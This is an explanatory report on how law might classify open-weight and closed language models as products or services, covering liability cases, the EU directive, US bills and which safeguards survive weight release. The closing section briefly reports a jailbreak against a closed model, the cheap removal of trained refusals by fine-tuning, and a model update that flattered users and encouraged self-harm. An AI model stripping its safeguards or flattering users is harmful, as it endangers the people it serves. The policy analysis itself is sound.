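# Open-weight and closed language models: regulation as manufactured goods or as services

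## What open-weight, closed and locally run models are

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests with text, code or other output. Companies supply them to the public in two ways. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic with Claude or OpenAI with GPT-5.6, keeps the model on computers it controls, and customers send requests to it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes it as a file, which anyone with enough hardware can download, change and run without dealing with the developer again. Governments regulate manufactured goods largely by imposing duties on the maker before sale, and services largely by imposing duties on the supplier for as long as the service continues. Legislators in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom now have to decide which approach suits language models, and whether open-weight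 and closed models need different approaches.

### What is in the file

The file holds weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They start out random, and the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes the trained weights as billions of values that encode patterns, from statistical relationships between words to factual associations.

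Running a model means loading the weights into a computer's memory and doing arithmetic with them. Software cuts the user's request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. None of this alters the weights, so a copy downloaded today will work the same way in ten years. The weights can't run without such software, but it is free and easy to find. InfoQ (2026) lists six programs that can run Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026.

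A customer of a closed model receives only its output. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives the weights and can generate as many answers as the hardware allows, even offline. A locally run model runs on hardware the user controls, with no provider in between. Open-weight models are often not run locally, because many companies download the weights and sell access to the models.

### From training to use

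Kimi K3 shows how many parties can be involved between a model's training and its use. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, developed the model and began offering it to customers as an online service on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, so K3 was a closed model to everyone outside Moonshot for the first eleven days.

The weights went up on Hugging Face, a model host, which is a site that stores weights and lets others download them. A host's page for a model also includes ready-made commands for running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the page for K3's successor, is an example. Hugging Face can take the weights down, but it can't control copies that people have already made.

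The next group is those who modify the weights. They decide what their altered copies do and can publish them in turn. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, published a version of K3 in its own number format. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, lists that version beside Moonshot's original. Cloud companies then rent out the machines. Lambda, for example, has instructions for running K3 on 16 of its chips. It controls the hardware, and the customer chooses what runs on it.

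A service operator runs the model and offers it to others. On the day K3 was released, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service under its own terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. An operator can read and filter requests, turn customers away and switch the service off. A user may be a customer of one of these firms, or may download the weights and act as their own operator, in which case nobody else sees the requests.

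With a closed model, one company fills most of these roles. The developer stores the weights, makes every change to them and runs the service, sometimes on rented machines. Its customers depend on its decisions. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in mid-2026, according to AI Central, every application that relied on them had to move to another model or stop working. That dependence also makes supervision possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a closed developer can detect misuse, improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights.

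The developer of an open-weight model retains control over it only through a licence. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell copies of K3 free of charge. A business that sells access to the running model ("Model as a Service" in the licence) must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. Moonshot supplies everything "as is", without warranty, and disclaims all liability. It thus already treats distributing copies and serving the model as separate businesses, and requires a further contract only for serving. Moonshot can sue over a breach, but it has no way to detect one on a private computer.

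### What "homegrown" can mean

People describe three quite different things as homegrown models, and the word blurs who made what.

A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers as its weights, and whoever trains it must supply the data, chips and skill. For anything close to K3, the cost rules out private individuals. A home-modified model starts with somebody else's finished weights, which an individual trains further on a smaller set of examples. This further training, or fine-tuning, often uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. AI Central estimates that this takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most models run. A model that someone has only downloaded is homegrown only in that it runs on a home computer, since the developer produced all of its weights.

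The lines between these categories are less clear in practice. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro, the company's flagship of October 2026, is a further-trained K3, so the same kind of training that produces a home-modified model can also produce a major commercial release when a company spends enough on it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of its weights in early November, again some days after the service had opened. An open-weight model may also descend from a closed one. The Stack describes Muse Glimmer as a distillation of Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained the small downloadable model to imitate a larger one whose weights it has not released.

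### Open-weight and open-source

Newspapers and companies often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. In ordinary software, open source means that the public can read and alter the human-readable code from which the program is built. Weights are closer to the finished program. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the code that produced them. AI Central puts Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GLM-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in this group, and contrasts them with OLMo, which the research institute AI2 releases with its training data, training code and evaluation methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also describes its model as open source. The model has 375 billion parameters ("parameter" is another word for a weight). In the paper's comparison with four open-weight rivals, it comes first on two benchmarks and second on eight more.

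Writers still use "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. SGLang's guide calls K3 "open-source", while Willison notes that Moonshot consistently uses "open weight" in its own materials. Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* puts "open source" in quotation marks.

The distinction matters most to outsiders who want to inspect a model. Without the training data, they cannot trace the model's sources, check them for bias or judge whether their use infringed copyright. The distinction matters much less for control, because anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model with or without the data.

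### What hardware a model needs

Memory is the main constraint on running a model locally. The amount needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each takes up. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Storing it in eight or four bits instead (quantisation) makes the file smaller but the weights less precise. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at 51.8 gibibytes in 16-bit form and 28.8 in eight-bit form.

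At about four bits per weight, a model of this size fits on a good home computer. The Hugging Face page *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers Meta's 30-billion-weight model as a 16.8-gigabyte file for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. InfoQ recommends 24 to 32 gigabytes, which means a high-end Mac or a gaming PC. 葉 reported in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算* (2026) that Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026, takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on Macs with at least 32 gigabytes of memory.

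K3 is about a hundred times larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one token. The model consists largely of 896 specialised blocks, or "experts", and sends each token through 16 of them. This design reduces computation but saves little memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Even at four-bit precision, the file takes up 1.56 terabytes. SGLang's smallest set-up for K3 is one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips; on older hardware, its set-ups use 16 H200 chips or 32 H100s. Hyperstack, a cloud company, rents out the 32-chip arrangement for $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day, and notes that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for efficient service.

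Some cases fall in between. NVIDIA's *DGX Station* page for developers describes running GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model, across two of the company's desk-side machines. People willing to wait longer for answers can also use less expensive hardware, up to a point. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes experimental software that runs a model of K3's size class slowly, with only 25 gigabytes of memory. For now, though, most people who want K3 will rent chips or buy answers from a service operator, so they will depend on a company in a way that users of a model like Muse Glimmer need not.

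### How far open models trail closed ones

If open-weight models were much weaker than closed ones, it would matter less which rules applied to them. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that scores about the same. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in June 2026 on its general index of capabilities, according to AI Central. An earlier AISI report, using outside data, put it at four to eight months.

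AISI's July 2026 study covered only cyberattacks and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Clark (2026) gives the interval as 4.3 months in the newsletter *Import AI 465*. The upper figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model must break into without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

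AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders of a real company. It also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Measuring the lag in months is also difficult because progress comes in jumps. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the level closed models had reached just before that jump, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

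In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading models. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, although it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Another test asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

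The gap is much smaller on general work. In Moonshot's published results, K3 scored 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 67.5% on a programming test, compared with 94.1% and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also places K3 very near the frontier at release, and points out that Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute. By October, Moonshot was reporting a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on a test of command-line work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). A single figure for "the gap" therefore hides the fact that an open-weight model can nearly match the best closed ones at office work and programming but be well behind them at breaking into computers.

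Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a country regulating them will often be dealing with a foreign developer and a copy of the model within its own borders.

Such a copy is much like a manufactured product. Its maker has finished with it, its owner may be free to sell it on, it works without the maker's further help, and nobody can recall it remotely. Meta markets Muse Glimmer this way, in a line quoted by The Stack: "you own the weights, the runtime, and the data". But people can also use the same K3 weights on Moonshot's or NVIDIA's computers, under terms of service, where the company can monitor use and refuse requests. Is a downloadable model, then, more like a manufactured product or a supervised service?

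## How the law tells a good from a service, and where language models fall

Courts have been sorting software into goods and services for decades, mainly because the two carry different liability. Someone injured by a defective product can usually sue its maker under strict liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Someone harmed by a service, such as a client who followed bad legal advice, normally has to prove that the supplier was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person in that trade would have been.

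Negligence is hard to prove against the developer of a language model because the evidence lies in months of training on data that most developers keep private. Strict liability lets the claimant start from what the model did rather than how the developer behaved. In the United States, though, this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Every copy of Kimi K3 is identical, so a dangerous answer almost always comes from the design rather than a flaw in one copy. In many states, a claimant who challenges a design must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to proving carelessness.

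Judges usually justify strict liability by arguing that makers know more than buyers about the dangers of their products and can spread the cost of accidents through their prices. Both reasons apply to a developer that sells subscriptions. A developer that gives its weights away knows just as much about the dangers, but it can't spread the cost this way because it doesn't charge for the weights.

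### The tests

American courts often start from section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and it is not binding until a court adopts it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also covers other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods, but it excludes services.

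Tangibility is the oldest test but the least helpful one for software, so courts also look at other features. The buyer of a good gains control of it, while the supplier of a service keeps control of whatever does the work. A sale is over once the buyer has the good, while a service lasts as long as the supplier keeps performing it. Goods also tend to be sold to the general public in identical copies. For this last feature, the drafters of section 19 pointed to sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as a good and software written for a single customer as a service.

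These tests give mixed results for language models. Downloaded weights meet every test for a good except tangibility. A chat subscription transfers no control to the customer and continues from month to month, as a service does, but millions of customers use the same model, which looks like mass supply of a good. A consultancy that fine-tunes a model for one bank is arguably performing a service, even though the bank receives the weights.

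### Mushrooms, horseradish and downloads

Product liability law may treat a tangible object as a product but not the information in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* picked and ate mushrooms that left them needing liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California refused to apply strict liability to the publisher because the ideas in the book, unlike its paper and binding, were not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, whose makers other courts had held strictly liable. It likened a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. It also remarked in passing that software might belong with the charts if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

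The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A language model shares features with both the book and the chart. Its answer reads like a page of the mushroom book, but a program calculated that answer for a particular user, and the program may have failed to work as intended.

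Three months after the horseradish case, the same court held in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (C-410/19) that supplying software electronically, for a fee and with a permanent licence, is a sale of goods. Computer Associates had ended its contract with The Software Incubator, an agent that promoted its downloadable software in the UK, and the agent claimed compensation that EU law gives only to agents who sell "goods". The court reasoned that software has a market value, that a download does the same job as a disc, and that a paid permanent licence amounts to a transfer of ownership.

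By that logic, a company that bought a permanent copy of a model's weights would have bought goods. A monthly subscriber would not have, and neither would someone who downloaded K3, because that download is free. But the ruling interprets a law on commercial agents. Although it answered the objection that a download cannot be goods, it did not decide who is liable when a download harms someone.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

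The first major American ruling on a chatbot came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued, among other things, that strict liability could not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue.

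Conway held that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained about what the characters said, including sexual remarks and remarks about suicide. She had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, had hit someone. That claim also concerned how the app worked, not the information in it.

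This line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a taxi app. A chatbot's age checks are separate from its model, but its human mannerisms appear only in its words, and the same weights produce both the mannerisms and the message.

Conway's treatment of Google matters more for open-weight models. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and so made that product defective. Conway thought it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. She let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and provided computing services suited to Character.AI's needs. A developer that publishes weights falls between these two situations because it supplies the component and not just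 the idea, but may not know which company installs it.

Conway did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death, because a judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. She was also "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, which left the company free to argue the point later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that early wins like this one give claimants false hope. No jury tested the theory, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

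Later claimants have used the same approach, beginning with *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a dead teenager's parents filed in California in August 2025. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, takes *Garcia* as confirmation that courts now look at a system's function and design. That is a generous reading of one trial judge's preliminary ruling. In April 2026 McWaters and Stubblefield, in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, said courts were still working out what "product" and "defect" mean in AI cases. Character.AI and OpenAI both run their chatbots themselves, so neither case shows how the law would treat a developer that has only published a model file.

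### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU legislators have settled by statute much of what American judges are deciding case by case. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start a day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. The old rules still govern anything placed on the market before then, including the copies of K3 that Europeans have already downloaded.

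The directive treats software as a product whether it is installed on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as an online service. It lists AI systems among its examples and treats their developers as manufacturers. A closed model is therefore a product too, and its classification no longer depends on tangibility or transfer. As under the older law, the directive does not apply to "services as such" or to information, such as the contents of an e-book. When a model gives a wrong answer, the better reading is that the defect lies in the software that generated it, since the directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a product that it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. A developer might still argue that the answer is only information, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

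A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including the likely behaviour of children, and warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Claimants do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit from this presumption.

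Control also matters after the product is on the market. Normally a manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A closed developer can change its model at any time, so it remains responsible throughout. Moonshot can publish a better version of K3 but cannot install it on anyone's computer. A claimant could argue that publishing a new version is a way of supplying an update, and Moonshot could answer that the directive excuses manufacturers when an owner fails to install one.

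Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. The old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Only natural persons can claim, and purely financial losses are not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports a warning from JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves. The directive would not help them recover the money, even if the agent was defective.

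It also fits deliberate misuse badly. The directive describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude a criminal who uses a model to break into a stranger's computer. The victim would have to establish that the public is entitled to expect safeguards against this in a downloadable file. If a court then found the model defective for lacking them, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability. Americans would have similar trouble proving a defect, though Congress has not given model developers the statutory protection it gave gun makers.

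#### Free software

The directive's most important provision for open-weight developers exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models fit that description poorly, because they come without training code or, like K3, under a licence that restricts some businesses.

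The commercial condition may be the greater obstacle. Putting software on an open repository is not in itself commercial, and in principle neither is supply by a non-profit, so AI2's fully open OLMo is a strong candidate for the exemption. But the directive covers free products if the supply has a business character, such as in a sponsoring campaign, so a company that gives away weights while selling access to the same model looks commercial. If a manufacturer builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the manufacturer, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

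#### National adoption

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law passed and will apply from 9 December. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Courts in late countries will have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, because a directive cannot impose duties on private companies by itself.

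Some differences between countries will remain after every country has acted. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Finland has long excluded this defence and will continue to do so, which could matter a great deal for models that behave in ways their developers did not expect.

For losses outside the directive, claimants depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

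### The AI LEAD Act

The nearest American equivalent is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue over them in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise, and strictly liable for a system that was unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it.

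The bill is broader than the EU directive. It counts financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as harm, and it does not exempt free software. It defines a deployer, the party that uses or operates a system, broadly enough to include a private person running a model at home. Deployers would normally be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. An American company that sells access to a Chinese model could therefore have to pay for the Chinese developer's mistakes. The National Law Review notes that the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred earlier, and questions whether that is fair.

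The AI LEAD Act is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracker page *AI LEAD Act*, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Some of the federal safety bills of 2026 also have liability clauses. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. For now, Americans must rely on state law and on judges' willingness to follow *Garcia*.

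### One model supplied in five ways

Suppose someone asks a model about a prescription drug. The model recommends ten times the safe dose, and the user ends up in hospital. Experts agree that an ordinary safety measure would have prevented the answer. The developer released the model after 9 December 2026, and the EU country involved has adopted the directive.

With a chat subscription, the developer also operates the service, so in the EU it is the manufacturer of the product that caused the injury. No contract, including its terms of service, can limit its liability to the injured person. In the US, the claimant would sue the same company but would have to argue that a safeguard was missing, because the mushroom case would weigh against a claim about the wrong number in the answer. If the court regarded the chatbot as a service, the claimant would have to prove negligence.

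With a **paid programming interface**, another company pays to connect its own health app to the model, and the patient uses that app. Under EU law the app company is a manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The developer is also liable if its model was a defective component, and the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The developer is not liable if the defect was due to the app's design, for instance because the app company had instructed the model to answer every question about doses. American law allows a similar claim against the maker of a component, and *Garcia* suggests that close technical collaboration strengthens that claim. The two companies may agree on which of them ultimately pays.

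When a user downloads free weights and runs them at home, the EU's product liability directive applies only if the developer supplied the weights commercially. The developer is then liable for defects that existed at release, and the "as is" clause in a licence such as K3's does not protect it against an injured user. American law draws a similar distinction. Section 20 of the *Restatement* extends strict liability to businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. This would cover a company that uses free weights to advertise its paid service, if the court accepted that weights are a product.

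Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that running a downloaded model in-house makes the company responsible for securing and monitoring it, often without the promises of compensation that come with a hosted service. If the health app ran on downloaded weights, then in the EU its maker would be liable to the patient and might have no one to recover the money from.

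A model preinstalled on a laptop is the easiest case under the old tests, because the customer buys a physical object with the model inside. In the EU, the laptop maker is liable for the whole machine, including the model it chose to install. The model's developer is also liable if it supplied the weights commercially. If both are outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer, and a shop becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company within a month. In many American states, everyone who sold the laptop could face a strict liability claim. The claimant must still show a defect in design, because selling a physical object was not enough to make the mushroom book's publisher liable for its contents.

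A third party might fine-tune an open-weight model, making it less cautious about medicines, and upload the result. Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of a new product. Unless product safety rules such as the AI Act set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The new manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it had not altered. This defence is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a model, because a little further training can affect a model's answers on any subject. The original developer would argue that the defect did not exist when it published the weights.

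But that defence is weaker when the developer publishes weights for anyone to modify. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and K3's licence expressly allows changes. On a literal reading, the developer would therefore control the stranger's work and remain liable for it. However, the directive does not treat merely making it technically possible to add other companies' components as consent, and it would be odd to say that a developer controls the work of somebody it has never met. Still, a licence gives actual permission, and courts will have to decide how much that matters. A developer that had foreseen such fine-tuning in its risk assessment would have a further problem, because the modification might then not count as substantial.

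American courts have already considered whether a manufacturer is liable after someone else alters its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable for its design after an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court added that a maker may still have a duty to warn about changes it can foresee. Developers of open-weight models know that people remove safeguards by fine-tuning, so they would struggle to call this unforeseeable. The U.S. Senate's bill would go further, counting a change as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The developer would escape strict liability only for harm caused solely by such a change.

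The stranger may owe nothing under the directive, because a hobbyist who shares the altered copy for free, outside any business, has not placed a product on the market. The patient would then have to prove negligence under national law against someone who may be anonymous and have no money. If the original developer's defence also succeeds, nobody pays under the directive. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation funds for such cases.

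## Which safeguards travel with a model and which stay with its provider

Liability law applies only after someone has been harmed, and preventing that harm depends on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are in the weights, from system-level safeguards, which are part of the service a company runs around them. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is an example of the first kind, and a program that screens what users ask is an example of the second. A download includes only the model-level safeguards.

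A person who runs an open-weight model at home avoids every safeguard that a company has to operate: screening, identity checks, account monitoring, bans, compulsory updates and withdrawal. Safeguards built into the weights remain, at least at first. Experiments since 2025 show that users can remove a model's refusals for very little money, but that teaching it a subject the developer kept out of its training is much harder.

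### What a commercial provider does

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the September versions, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the form for general use, with extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can help or harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. The November versions keep this arrangement, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Most of the difference between them must therefore come from systems that Anthropic runs around the weights.

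The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. A developer can delete text on dangerous subjects before training begins so that the model never learns it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Outsiders know little about how thoroughly other companies filter. Stella Biderman, who studies the technique at the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that the big developers are "incredibly secretive" about it.

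Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests by giving them many such requests and rewarding them for declining. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, OpenAI said it had done more of this training so that the model would refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. For example, a model trained not to explain how a virus spreads still contains that information.

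Classifiers are programs separate from the model, so their operator can replace them without retraining it. They read requests, answers or both, and flag those that look dangerous. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation of the model. A flagged biology question may go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the range of biology questions that triggered this was sometimes comically broad.

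Providers also control who can use which models and abilities. Organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research or cyber defence must apply through one of two verification programmes. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and planned to extend them later to more defenders. Staged access like this lets a company see how a small number of known customers use a model before it admits others.

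A provider can watch for misuse while customers use its model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, which allows the company to look for patterns across many requests as well as check them one at a time. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI may respond to serious violations by closing the account, banning the person's other accounts and trying to block new ones.

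Finally, a provider can correct a model's safeguards after release. A US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 after the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The model returned to service on 1 July 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Five weeks later, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Both changes reached every customer without their having to install anything.

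The table shows what happens to each measure when a developer publishes the weights and someone runs them at home.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | For someone who has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the weights | Remains, though the owner can try to teach the model what it lacks |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Remain until someone removes them, which costs little |
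| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | On the operator's computers | Absent unless the owner chooses to run them |
| Identity checks | In the operator's sign-up process | Absent |
| Monitoring and bans | In the operator's records | Absent |
| Staged access | In the developer's release plan | Over, because publication admits everyone |
| Correction after release | On the operator's computers | Optional, because the owner can keep the old version |
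| Withdrawal | On the operator's computers | Impossible for existing copies, though a model host can stop new downloads |
| Licence terms | In contract and copyright law | Still binding, but nobody can see a breach |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to illustrate correction and withdrawal. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

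Any company that sells access to an open-weight model can apply system-level safeguards to it. Developers can also publish a classifier alongside the weights for a hospital or school that wants one. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable but trivial for the model's owner to disable. A customer who dislikes one operator's screening can also switch to a less strict operator that offers the same model.

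Staged access can still help before publication. A developer could use a period like K3's eleven days as a closed model to look for unexpected misuse, and postpone publishing the weights if it found any.

### How long refusals last

Removing refusals from open weights takes some further training or a similar alteration. As early as 2024, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma estimated in *Open-Access AI* that a determined person could do it for less than $200. Most people don't need to spend even that, because others have already shared altered models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of these models are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

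Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that companies may weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it on their own harmless documents, and may not notice because standard tests often miss the change.

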